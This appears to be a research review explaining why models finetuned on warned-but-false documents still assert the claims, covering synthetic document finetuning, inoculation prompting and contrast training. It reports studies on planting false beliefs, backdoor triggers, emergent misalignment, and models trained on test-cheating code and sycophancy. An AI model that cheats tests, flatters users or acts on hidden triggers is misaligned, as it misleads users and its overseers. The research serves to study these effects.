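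A weaker warning signal removes most of that protection. Suppose $f$ is 0.5 at the claim's position because attention carries only part of the warning there. The framing weight then gets half the gradient and counts for half as much, so it supplies a fifth of the total change. Starting from −4, $w_s$ ends at 2.4, and the claim has a probability of 0.92 without the warning, compared with 0.98 after training without warnings. These numbers are invented, but Mayne and colleagues found a similarly small gap between documents with and without warnings.

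The training texts all share a document format as well as a warning, while the test questions come in a chat. If the format had a third weight and all three weights started at 0, each would reach 1.33, and the model would still state the claim with a probability of 0.79 when asked a plain question in a chat. This is roughly why SDF works. Training attaches much of a claim to its subject, so the model states the claim in conversations that look nothing like a news article, and for the same reason it states the claim when there is no warning.

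### What counts as a contrast case

Contrast cases have to be about the claim. Hardly any of the ordinary web pages used in SDF would mention the planted fact. For pages that don't, both $s$ and $f$ are 0 in the toy model, so training on them constrains neither weight and can't teach a model to deny the fact when asked.

Documents that tell the true story constrain $w_s$ because they mention the subject and give a different outcome. This fits the lower belief rates Mayne and colleagues found when they added corrections or mixed in documents with local negation.

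Sutradhar and Roger show that a real model can learn to make its answers depend on context when training includes suitable contrasts. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact in a masked tag before it. They also trained it on the original model's answers to ordinary requests that had no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. Then they put facts that were not in the training data in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

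A tag that states a fact is only loosely comparable to a warning, because the model can copy the fact from the tag, whereas a warning only comments on a fact that the model has to get from elsewhere. The number of facts probably matters too. One claim is easy to store, but with ten thousand facts it may be easier to learn a general rule for using the tag than to store each one.

### Denials that don't last

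In the first phase of the Vesuvius experiment, Mayne and colleagues used questions and answers that were close to contrast cases. Belief in the claim rose quickly once training continued without them. The researchers conclude that a model can learn a solution that denies the claim, but that this solution is unstable under further training.

The toy model explains the first half of this result but not the second. Suppose training has reached $w_s = -2$ and $w_f = 6$, and the contrast cases are then removed. The logit in the documents is still 4, so the push on each weight is only 0.02 and keeps shrinking. Raising $w_s$ to 0, where the claim has a probability of 0.5 without a warning, would take about fifty times as long as the original climb from 0 to 4. Real models move towards the claim much faster, so something missing from the toy model must be moving them.

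One candidate is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every trained weight slightly at each step. In the toy model, it would gradually even out the two weights and restore the solution in which each equals 2. Another candidate is the rest of the document. The loss of 1.12 that Mayne and colleagues report corresponds to a typical probability of about 33% per token, so the model still has plenty to learn from each story after it has learned the central claim. Details about lava flows and evacuations imply an eruption, and storing each one may make the eruption itself more likely to appear in the model's answers.

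The model may also have stored the claim about the eruption during the first phase while learning to deny it in conversation, and then lost the habit of denying it. All three explanations are conjecture, but the last would be fairly easy to check by applying a truth probe to the model at the end of the first phase.

Penman describes the solution in which the model heeds the warning as sitting in an "unstable basin". Not every solution in which the model rejects the claim can be unstable, because a model that Penman trained with edited gradients kept treating the story as fiction when training continued. The instability seems to depend on how a model came to reject the claim.

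### Suggested causes in the training setup

Penman suggests that finetuning might lose the framing because it makes up a small share of each document's tokens. Repeating the warnings around every relevant sentence hardly changed the belief rate, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. This may be because extra warning tokens mainly train the model to write warnings. After a few hundred documents, those warnings are probably easy to predict, so their loss is low and they produce little gradient.

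Low diversity is a more promising explanation, but more varied documents about the same claim are unlikely to help if all of them carry warnings, because the warning remains a constant feature. Slocum and colleagues found that this kind of variety can strengthen belief. With the number of training steps fixed, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 made little difference for plausible facts but reduced belief in one egregious fact from 80% to 50%.

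Pretraining data also mixes a false story with a huge amount of other text about the same people and events. A model that raised the probability of Sheeran's victory everywhere would do worse on every accurate report of the race, so those reports would serve as contrast cases. The success of corrections and local negation supports this idea, but nobody has shown that negation neglect disappears when researchers spread warned documents through realistic pretraining data.

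The effect of the learning rate is largely untested. Some researchers suspect that finetuning's large steps overshoot what the documents justify, and that smaller steps, closer to those of pretraining, would let a model weigh the warning properly. Current practice varies widely. *Propensities Please* (2026) typically uses a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, and its models usually answer more than 80% of questions about the planted facts correctly after training on two million tokens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a rate ten times lower. In the toy model the learning rate makes no difference, because both weights take equal steps whatever the step size. If it matters in practice, it must act through something the toy model omits, such as noise from training on a few documents at a time.

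The amount of training seems to matter. In a forum comment on the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, Ivanov points out that the effect is weaker for repeated warnings when there are fewer training steps. Repeated warnings may therefore only delay the model's uptake of a claim, and a study that stopped training early could wrongly conclude that they prevent it.

LoRA is the remaining suspect, since the stable results up to rank 64 don't show what happens when researchers train all the weights. But there is a simple reason to doubt that a low rank prevents a model from preserving a warning. A rank-one addition to a matrix computes

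$$BAx = b\,(a \cdot x)$$

where $b$ is a single column and $a$ a single row. It always adds the same vector $b$, but the amount depends on the input. The two weights of the toy model would fit into $a$, whether they are 2 and 2 or −2 and 6. Even the smallest LoRA therefore has room for a claim that depends on a warning, although training may not find it.

### What small updates tend to learn

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what LoRA finetuning adds to a model. Out-of-context reasoning means using information from training documents that are not in the prompt. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options without labelling them as risky, then tested whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker. In another, the model learned distances between "City 12345" and other places, and had to identify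 the city.

They trained a LoRA in a single layer and looked at the vectors it added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On every task they analysed this way, the vectors nearly all lay along the same line. The finetuning had in effect learned a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes the model towards a concept. Training such a vector directly, without LoRA, worked as well or better on these tasks.

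A fixed vector is an extreme case of the behaviour in the toy model, because the model adds it whether or not there is a warning. If finetuning on the Sheeran documents mostly teaches the model to add an "Olympic champion" vector at Sheeran's name, it isn't obvious where the model would store the warning. Slocum and colleagues report something similar for SDF without web pages or tags. They ran a small Qwen model on ordinary web text before and after finetuning, and found that the average difference in its activations strongly encoded the planted fact. Their explanation is that many training documents open with the false fact, so a constant bias towards it helps the model predict them.

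However, a fixed vector can produce behaviour that depends on context. Wang and colleagues also trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the vector at the final position every time, and the model still behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to change the attention queries at that position so that they pick up the trigger when it is present. When the researchers restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working. A model that already recognises warnings could presumably use the same mechanism to assert a claim only after a warning.

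These experiments are limited evidence about planted facts. For the city task, the researchers chose to add the trained vector only at the code name, so the experiment doesn't show that finetuning would confine it there. Vectors from different training runs also had little in common, although they worked similarly. The tasks taught a tendency or a hidden identity, whereas a story like Sheeran's has many more details.

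The rank-one experiment by Slocum and colleagues comes closer, since it used full SDF documents. Ten passes through the documents implanted a strong belief, even though a rank-one adapter has only 16,384 numbers for an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix. A detailed false belief can therefore fit into an update that adds a single direction to each matrix it changes. This makes the steering-vector account more plausible for planted facts, but the documents had no warnings, so the experiment doesn't show what such an update would do with a warning.

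### Filling in what the documents leave out

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why finetuned models connect things that merely occur together. They finetuned five language models on data about invented people with paired attributes. Some pairs made sense, such as living in Paris and speaking French, and others were arbitrary, such as a country and a programming language. The training data included both attributes for only 20% of the people, and the researchers tested whether the models would supply the missing attribute for the rest.

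The models did this almost perfectly for the sensible pairs. For arbitrary pairs, the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates ranged from 0.15 to 4.55, where 0 is perfect and guessing would give about 4.5. Most results were much better than guessing, so a model can learn that people who live in France write Java just because a few examples combine the two.

The proposed cause lies in how the model builds its matrices. Attention multiplies two trained matrices together, as LoRA does with $B$ and $A$. For a simple one-layer transformer, Huang and colleagues prove that training two factors tends towards a product with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Training the product as a single matrix tends towards a small sum of squared entries instead. A small example shows the difference. Let the rows be two people and the columns two attributes, with one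 entry missing:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum of squares is $3 + x^2$, which is smallest when $x = 0$, so minimising it doesn't give the second person the missing attribute. The nuclear norm falls from about 2.24 when $x = 0$ to its minimum of 2 when $x = 1$, so minimising it does give the second person the attribute, copying the first person's pattern. In the one-layer model, the two factors and the single matrix both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the two factors generalised to the missing attributes.

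Mayne and colleagues trained a separate model for each claim, so this theory doesn't predict that their warnings should work, even though the claim and the warning always occur together. Suppose the first column means "documents carry a warning" and the second means "the claim is false when someone asks". A single claim then gives only the bottom row, with no complete row to copy from. The theory isn't needed to explain why the warning fails in the two-weight toy model, because that model has just one output, which makes the two norms the same.

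The theory suggests that training on many claims might help if the model also learned from plain denials that some of the warned claims were false. It could then infer that the others were false too. The small attempt by Mayne and colleagues had mixed to negative results, perhaps because of its size, or perhaps because a theory about one layer doesn't extend to a model that has to recognise a warning several sentences away from the claim.

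### A shift in what counts as real

SDF can also change how a model treats things its documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about AI systems with particular habits, such as promoting themselves. Then they asked it whether unrelated people and companies were real or fictional. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%.

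This is consistent with finetuning partly teaching models a general tendency to treat things as real, rather than teaching them only that the entities in the documents are real. Such a tendency could help explain why models finetuned on stories labelled as fiction still assert them, but no experiment has tested the connection. Truth probes gave a somewhat different result. They separated real from made-up entities less well after finetuning, mainly because real entities looked less real, not because made-up ones looked more real.

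Putting a masked tag on every document cut the model's belief in well-known fictional entities from 51.7% to 25.7% on average. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained with contrasts kept most of its ability to tell real entities from invented ones. Both results suggest that training causes less of a general shift when the model can attach what it learns to a particular context.

Nutter and colleagues also found much less of this damage when they trained the update on the base model and then added it to the finished chat model, which assigned a 25% probability to Harry Potter being real. They compared this procedure with training the chat model directly, using five of the false claims from Mayne and colleagues. Belief in the claims scored 82 out of 100 with the base-model update and 93 with direct training. Claims therefore take hold almost as well when the update comes from a model that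 has never learned to be an assistant, though this alone doesn't show whether such a model also ignores warnings.

Clément Dumas, a co-author of *Believe It or Not*, has posted 24 LoRA adapters online that could help answer that. They were trained on the Sheeran documents, with and without warnings, from base and chat versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using three learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ and several random seeds. The collection doesn't include belief rates, but running the standard questions on the adapters would show whether the learning rate, or starting from a base model, affects how much of the warning the model retains.

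## When context during training does change what is learned

Mayne and colleagues put warnings in every training document, but their models still learned to treat the claim as true. In other experiments, a few words of context have largely determined what a model learned. Models have learned to rely more on statements that follow one meaningless string than on statements that follow another. A single sentence at the top of each training conversation has kept a model from picking up a habit that all the conversations display. An explanation of negation neglect has to account for these cases, which also suggest what the warnings lack.

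### Learning which source to trust

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn from experience which statements to take seriously. The researchers turned facts about 4,000 famous people into six question-answer pairs per person. They replaced most of the names with random aliases, so a model might learn that xyz was a queen without learning who xyz is.

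Separate training texts, called definitions, supply the identity. Each contains a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The two main tags are random strings of six characters. Definitions with the reliable tag always agree with the answers about that alias, and those with the unreliable tag never do. For example, an unreliable definition might link abc to Socrates while the answers about abc describe somebody who lived in the UK. Each tag covered about 1,000 people in the first stage of training.

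In the second stage, the researchers finetuned the same model, the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, only on definitions of new aliases. When they then asked questions about those aliases, the model did better on the ones whose definitions had come with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. Since the tags were random strings and the second stage contained no questions, the model must have learned in the first stage how much to rely on each tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learns from later text.

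The training loss on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags. This resembles the Vesuvius experiment, in which a model predicted the documents equally well whether or not it believed them. Here, though, the tag affected what the model believed.

A possible mechanism involves the direction of the gradients. If $L_D$ is the loss on a definition and $L_Q$ the loss on a question about the same alias, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the loss on the question by roughly

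$$\Delta L_Q \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_Q\cdot\nabla L_D$$

Learning a definition also teaches the model the answer to a question about it if the gradients for the two point in similar directions. If the gradients are at right angles, the model only gets better at writing the definition. Krasheninnikov's team measured this alignment on people the model had not yet trained on and found that it was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. They don't know what produces the alignment. Larger batches weakened the effect, which is consistent with small-batch noise causing it, but they also made the model worse at everything else.

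When a definition began with the tag, as in the standard order, the tag probably affected how the model stored the fact, and the model didn't have to recall the tag later to answer questions. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations while it answered, and the probes could not identify which tag an alias had come with. They could when the definitions began with the alias instead. A warning could in principle also affect how a model stores a claim without the model remembering the warning.

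The effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition, which fits the reversal curse. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a brand-new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, and they can't explain why. The model also absorbed some of the unreliable definitions. In the first stage, these made its answers slightly worse than having no definition, even though the training questions contradicted them every time.

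A side experiment used the words "is" and "is not" as the two tags and skipped the first stage. On questions that asked directly who an alias was, the model showed better learning of the "is" statements than of the "is not" statements. Indirect questions, such as where the person lived, showed no such difference. Local negation may therefore protect direct answers more reliably than inferences, at least in a model this small.

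### Why credibility and warnings have less effect

Slocum and colleagues knew of this result and looked for something similar in SDF. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, especially one that gives the model highly technical text. But this rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the drop may have little to do with credibility.

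The two results are compatible. In the experiment with tags, a model that relied on the wrong definitions did worse on thousands of training questions. SDF on a single claim doesn't penalize a model for treating an invented institute as reliable, because none of the training text shows that the institute was wrong. Any tendency to distrust unfamiliar institutions would have to come from pretraining, and apparently pretraining doesn't instill enough of it.

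Mayne and colleagues similarly suggest that warnings fail because models have rarely seen documents annotated this way, so they haven't learned how to update from them. Pretraining could teach this by including documents with warnings about many facts, together with other documents that coherently describe the same facts as false. Their small attempt at this gave mixed to negative results, but the experiment with tags shows that a model can learn what a marker means when it sees about a thousand examples of unreliable text with that marker, along with questions that expose the unreliability.

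This may also help to explain how models learn that Harry Potter is fictional. Many texts describe him as a character in books, but the content of the stories may matter too. One of the negation neglect researchers suggests, without much confidence, that a model needs a fictional frame to fit a fact into. A sentence about Hogwarts supplies that frame itself, so the model doesn't have to connect the sentence with a label elsewhere in the document, as it would with a sentence about the Olympic 100 metres. Simply labelling the Sheeran story as fiction didn't help, so the frame may have to come from a fiction the model has already learned.

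A small forum experiment offers weaker support for this idea than it first seemed to. Its author finetuned a model on a single false claim with various introductions. The model mostly ignored a plain denial, but believed the claim considerably less when the introduction attributed the story to a well-known fiction author or cited a credible expert calling it false. A reader pointed out that with only one claim, the model might have learned to disbelieve that claim without learning to use the introductions. The author agreed and added that the result came largely from differences in phrasing, as any mention of athletics or medals seemed to matter.

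That correction is probably more useful than the original finding. An introduction that mentions medals makes "medal" easier to predict in the story that follows, so predicting it depends less on what the model has stored. A study comparing fiction and denial as framings would have to use introductions that give the same amount of information about the claim.

### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

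Inoculation prompting is the best-known case in which context changes what finetuning teaches. Two teams described it under the same name in October 2025. Suppose some training conversations teach a model something useful along with a bad habit. The developers leave the answers unchanged but add an instruction to each prompt, asking for the bad habit. After finetuning, they use the model without the instruction.

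Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained on these answers ordinarily picks up both habits, but when every training conversation began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied to ordinary requests in English, still often in capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction preceded only the Spanish answers, the model learned to reply in French.

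The technique also reduces emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. The team trained models on three such datasets with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and found far less of this broader malice when it tested them without the prompt. One dataset contained only eccentric tastes in art and music, so the prompt can work even when the answers aren't harmful.

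Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four other settings in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on coding solutions that cheat by working just for the example in the prompt. For instance, when asked for a function to find the smallest prime divisor, with 10 as the example, such a solution always returns 2. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, presumably because the cheats still taught it to follow the format and write valid code.

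Both teams offer roughly the same explanation, which is that training has little left to change if the prompt already makes the model behave badly. The size of the push on a token is one minus its probability (see the previous section). Suppose a model would start its answer in Spanish 5% of the time, and the prompt raises this to 95%. The push falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so the model learns much less about speaking Spanish in general. Nothing in the prompt makes capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

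Several results support this. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training also prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish, and then found that "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The sentence could only have this effect because of what the model had learned about Bob. (A matching test with an assistant named Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.)

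The fifth case doesn't fit, because none of the prompts made the small Qwen model cheat before training, yet some of them still prevented it from learning to cheat. The researchers attribute this to the model's poor ability to follow instructions, which explains why the prompts failed to elicit cheating but not why some of them worked in training. A small change in wording can also make a large difference. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

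A warning around the Sheeran story has almost none of the effect of an inoculation prompt, because it barely helps the model predict the story.

### Lessons behind a switch

Inoculation doesn't remove everything a model learned from the bad examples. Tan and colleagues found that a short system prompt about the security of the model's code, which was not used in training, could still make an inoculated model broadly malicious. They suggest that the model may learn to show the trait only when some cue is present.

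The follow-up paper *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this *conditionalization*. It repeats and extends seven experiments from the two original papers, adding prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In several setups, these irrelevant prompts also suppressed what the model had learned, and inoculation prompts often suppressed the useful trait along with the bad one. In the insecure-code experiment, training with one ordinary system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce broad misalignment.

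So part of inoculation's apparent success comes from a mismatch between the training and test prompts. Using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt reduces the mismatch, because the model can no longer rely on one fixed string. This usually brought back the useful trait, but in most setups also some of the bad one. The size of the confound varied widely. For example, when the training answers were in Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts didn't suppress either habit.

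A 2026 experiment examined more directly what inoculated models had learned. The researcher finetuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice with different system prompts, then tested them with and without those prompts. On medical questions, a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how close it came to the bad advice in the training data.

| System prompt in training | Misaligned answers on other topics, no prompt | Closeness to the bad advice, no prompt | Closeness with the training prompt restored |
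|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 0.765 | – |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% | 0.048 | 0.787 |
| Neutral facts, such as one about mosquitoes in Iceland | 14.3% | 0.473 | 0.772 |

Without its training prompt, the inoculated model seemed to have learned almost nothing, but with the prompt restored, its advice was as bad as the uninoculated model's. The malicious prompt might explain this by itself, since it makes even the original model misbehave. The prompts that state neutral facts are better evidence. Restoring a sentence about mosquitoes, which gives no reason to offer bad medical advice, still raised the score from 0.473 to 0.772. Restoring either kind of prompt also moved the model's activations about halfway back towards those of the misaligned model.

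Misaligned behaviour was particularly easy to trigger in the model trained with neutral facts. When the system prompt stated that a standard piano has 88 keys, a fact absent from its training data, the model gave misaligned answers 17.3% of the time, while the original model gave none. This result comes from one fairly small model and one dataset, but it shows why good behaviour under an ordinary prompt is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned misaligned behaviour.

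Inoculation prompting can reduce a bad behaviour without making the good one more common. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tests 16 prompts, each in two positions, on maths problems where the user proposes a wrong answer. Some prompts reduced agreement with the user by up to 55.3 percentage points, but in every condition the models clearly corrected the mistake less than 0.6% of the time. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's reasoning.

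Harder cases can require much more detailed prompts. Another researcher trained models on cheating solutions designed to look realistic. A simple request to cheat did little to prevent the resulting misalignment, but a prompt that closely followed the instructions used to generate the data did prevent it. This result follows from the elicitation explanation, since a vague request doesn't make subtle cheating easy for the model to predict.

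### One phenomenon or two

The proposal that negation neglect and imperfect inoculation are the same phenomenon also covers backdoors. A backdoored model is supposed to do something, such as write insecure code, only when its prompt contains a trigger, but it sometimes does so without the trigger. In all three cases, developers train a model on text whose meaning depends on added context, and the model partly behaves as if that context had not been there.

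The effects of longer training give the comparison some support. Wichers and colleagues report that inoculation sometimes weakens with more epochs, and repeated warnings around a false claim also protect a model less as training goes on. A small push towards the unwanted behaviour would produce both results if it continued for long enough.

Inoculation usually works fairly well, but warnings usually don't. One of the researchers behind the negation neglect experiments suggests that studies of the two measure different things. On this view, context limits how far a lesson spreads to other behaviours but doesn't stop the model from learning the lesson itself. A model trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt should still get better at writing insecure code, but it shouldn't become malicious in general. The Sheeran experiments test for the claim in the documents, which is the lesson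 itself, so they show little protection.

Tan and colleagues provide evidence for this, since their inoculated models still showed the narrow behaviour in all three datasets without the prompt. They attribute this to the prompt describing general malice rather than the narrow behaviour. The other experiments support that explanation. A prompt about Spanish stopped the model from speaking Spanish, which was exactly what the answers taught. Wichers and colleagues reduced cheating on coding problems of the same kind as those in training. In the medical experiment, too, the bad advice itself largely disappeared without the prompt.

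Something similar happens with facts. Mayne and colleagues' model didn't come to believe a claim when a masked paragraph in the user's message had already described it. That paragraph is close to an inoculation prompt for a fact. If context only limited how far a belief spreads, the model should still have believed the claim itself.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers could train three models on the same bad behaviour, one with no added context, one with a warning against the behaviour and one with a request for it. They would then test each model on new examples of that behaviour and on other kinds of misconduct, using several unfamiliar prompts to check whether the behaviour depends on the prompt. If context only limits spread, both the warning and the request should reduce the other misconduct and leave the trained behaviour unchanged. If elicitation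 matters most, the request should reduce the trained behaviour much more than the warning does. The same design would work for the Sheeran documents if a masked summary of the story replaced the request and the tests included questions about related claims that the documents never mention.

### Tags that confine some things and not others

In SDF, Slocum and colleagues start each synthetic document with a masked tag, the word DOCTAG in angle brackets, which every later token can attend to. Together, the tag and the added web pages make the model mention the planted fact unprompted much less often, but it still asserts the fact when asked about it.

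A likely explanation is that training on the untagged web pages teaches the model not to bring up baking temperatures in a text about something else, but can't teach it to deny the false temperature when asked. If so, the tag confines only the behaviour for which the web pages provide a contrast.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted the context to control belief as well. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, aims to produce a single model that believes whatever fact a user puts in a tag in the system prompt. A few of the tagged facts in training are true, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The main training set has about 527,000 examples covering 1,025 facts, and 5.6% of the examples are ordinary conversations used as contrast cases.

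Belief in unseen facts rose from 65% with 100 different training facts to 86% with 10,000. Adding documents about the same facts stopped helping much after about 100 per fact. The model seems to have learned a general way of using the tag, which it couldn't have learned from any number of documents about one claim. This skill carried over less well to facts from two public datasets, where belief rose from about 16% with 100 training facts to about 60% with 4,000.

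When the researchers trained on documents alone, without the ordinary conversations, the models went along with false facts at least 56% of the time, even with no tag in the prompt. This failure is much like negation neglect, since every document included the context and the models behaved as if it didn't matter.

The learning rate mattered too. With the fact in the tag, belief reached the same level within 64 steps at three learning rates. With no tag, belief stayed at its original level only at the lowest rate, $6 \times 10^{-5}$, while at two and four times that rate the model came to believe the fact anyway. The two-weight example predicts no such difference, so large steps must harm gating in a way it doesn't capture. Lower learning rates are untested in Mayne and colleagues' setup, but this result makes them a more promising thing to try, even though the documents there had no contrast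 cases to help.

The larger Qwen3.6-27B behaved differently. After training on 1,000 or more tagged facts, it went along with about 90% of them, but at most 20% of its answers did so without mentioning the tag. It mostly treated the tag as something to follow, not as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger consider this a failure, but it is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a model to remember where a claim came from, although the source was in the prompt and the model didn't have to recall it from training.

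### What the successes have in common

No single ingredient appears in every success, but each has at least one that the warnings around the Sheeran story lack.

| Context in training | Makes the trained content easier to predict | Contrast cases | What the context changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable or unreliable tag | No | Questions that agree with one tag's definitions and contradict the other's | How much the model relied on new definitions |
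| Inoculation prompt | Usually | Usually none | How often the behaviour appeared without the prompt |
| DOCTAG | Very little | Web pages that don't mention the fact | Unprompted mentions, but not belief |
| Fact in a masked tag | Yes | Ordinary conversations without a relevant fact | Whether the model acted on the fact |
| Warning around a false story | Very little | None that deny the story | Almost nothing |

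Inoculation prompts work mainly by making the behaviour easy to predict, so training pushes the model less towards learning it as a general habit. The reliability tags work because relying on the wrong one causes errors on other training examples. Prompt-conditioned SDF has both advantages, and it also uses thousands of facts. The masked paragraph worked with a single claim, so many facts aren't always necessary, but they probably are when the model has to learn what a marker means.

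In a forum discussion titled *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, one of the inoculation researchers predicts that training on malicious behaviour after malicious prompts and good behaviour after ordinary ones would confine the malicious behaviour to the malicious prompts. This would protect ordinary users, but it would also deliberately create a backdoor. If someone had poisoned the training data, adding clean contrast cases might strengthen the hidden trigger instead of weakening it.

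Gating a false claim behind a warning has a similar drawback. The model would answer ordinary questions about Sheeran correctly but assert his victory whenever a prompt contained the warning. It would have learned that the warning introduces the claim, but not that the claim is false. The reliability tags came closer to teaching the right lesson, because they changed how much the model relied on a statement even when the tag was absent.

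## Ways to make the framing stick

Developers can try to preserve a framing by rewriting the documents, training the model on answers as well as documents, or changing the gradient before it updates the weights. Some version of each has worked on a planted claim. The methods differ mainly in how much someone has to know about the claim beforehand and in what the model learns about it.

### Rewriting the documents

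The simplest remedy is to move the denial into the sentence that states the claim. In the two cases Mayne and colleagues tested, this lowered the belief rate to 0% and 7%. It probably works because it changes the words the model has to predict, so the documents no longer contain a false sentence to store. The rewriting takes little effort because a language model can do it.

Deciding which sentences to rewrite is harder, because the developer has to know which ones are false before changing "won" to "did not win". Developers who generate the documents have a list of the false claims, but those who collect them from the web often have only a label for the whole page, such as a retraction notice. The page will mix false statements with true ones. A retracted paper may describe its methods and earlier research correctly, for example, so negating every sentence would introduce new errors.

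Rewriting a document to treat Sheeran's victory as a myth presumably also removes most of the story. That is a loss if the developer wants the model to know a false story, such as a conspiracy theory, well enough to recognise it. The tests of local wording covered only denial, so they don't show whether "In the novel, Sheeran wins" would preserve a fictional framing equally well.

Adding the true version of events requires even more knowledge and works less well, with a belief rate of 39.9%. It is also impossible when no true version exists. For example, if the claim is that an invented person is a dentist, that person has no real profession to state instead.

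Contrast cases can require less knowledge. In the Vesuvius experiment and in the prompt-conditioned training by Sutradhar and Roger, the original model supplied the contrasting answers, so nobody had to write down what was true. In the second study, models trained on documents alone, without such answers, went along with false facts up to 77% of the time when the prompt had no tag, depending on the learning rate. But the original model's answers can preserve only what it already believed, so they won't correct its existing errors.

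In the short training run by Mayne and colleagues, a masked paragraph describing the claim also kept the model from believing it. This method requires only a summary of the story, but it teaches the model nothing about the story's status.

Bad conduct is harder to rewrite than a false claim, because the transcript shows the assistant misbehaving. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* suggests a prompt that permits cheating but tells the model to acknowledge each instance and say that the prompt allowed it. This would put the framing inside the behaviour, much as local negation puts it inside the sentence. The essay also proposes adding contrast cases, which are conversations without the prompt on tasks where cheating is impossible. Its author knew of no tests of either idea.

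### Labelling sources from the start

If warnings fail because models have had little training in using them, pretraining could provide it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts a label, such as the source's web address, before each document and drops the labels near the end of pretraining. The method sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. Putting a suitable address in the prompt could also reduce harmful outputs, so the models had learned something about how content varies with its source.

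That benefit depends on having the address in the prompt, but the questions about Sheeran come with no label. Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) uses artificial languages with known hidden properties, and finds that models pretrained with tags are worse at inferring those properties from a short stretch of text. Perhaps a model that usually gets a label doesn't learn as well to identify the kind of text from the text itself.

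Neither study tested framing or later finetuning on false claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with reliability tags is closer to the problem. The tags worked because other training examples showed which statements were unreliable, which a source label alone doesn't do.

### Training on the answers too

A document about Sheeran's victory doesn't show the model how to answer questions about it, but developers can add training examples that do. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, finetuned four small chat models on 1,611 fact-checked false claims, each with a label and a correction, mixed at a 5% share into a larger set of truthful questions and answers. The models' average rate of rejecting other false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%.

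This approach carries over to new subjects to some extent. When Raza and colleagues trained only on health claims, the model rejected 84.2% of unseen health falsehoods and about 65% of political and scientific ones. Using more of this training data brought diminishing returns. Raising its share from 5% to 20% in Mistral-7B increased rejection from 79.0% to 85.0%, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 57.9 to 55.2. The models also trained on the corrections, so the experiment doesn't show that the labels themselves matter. The researchers also didn't systematically study whether such training makes models too ready to reject true statements.

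In-context distillation applies the same idea to a chosen framing. It exploits the fact that models can use a warning when they read it. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets the framing in its prompt and answers questions about the subject. Another copy, the student, gets only the questions and trains to match the teacher's answers while it also trains on the documents. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{documents}} + \beta\,D(\text{student},\ \text{teacher})$$

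where $D$ measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. The document term teaches the story, while the teacher term penalises the student for asserting it. In the two-weight example from earlier, the teacher term would play the part of the contrast cases, because the student has to give the right answer to a question with no warning in it.

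Penman tested this with Qwen3-8B on the documents about Sheeran and the invented dentist. At the end of training, 95% of the answers about Sheeran and all of the answers about the dentist treated the story as false. $\beta$ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 worked about equally well.

The drawback of distillation is that every subject needs its own questions and teacher answers. Penman had 74 further subjects to test but didn't run distillation on them, estimating that it would take about a thousand new questions.

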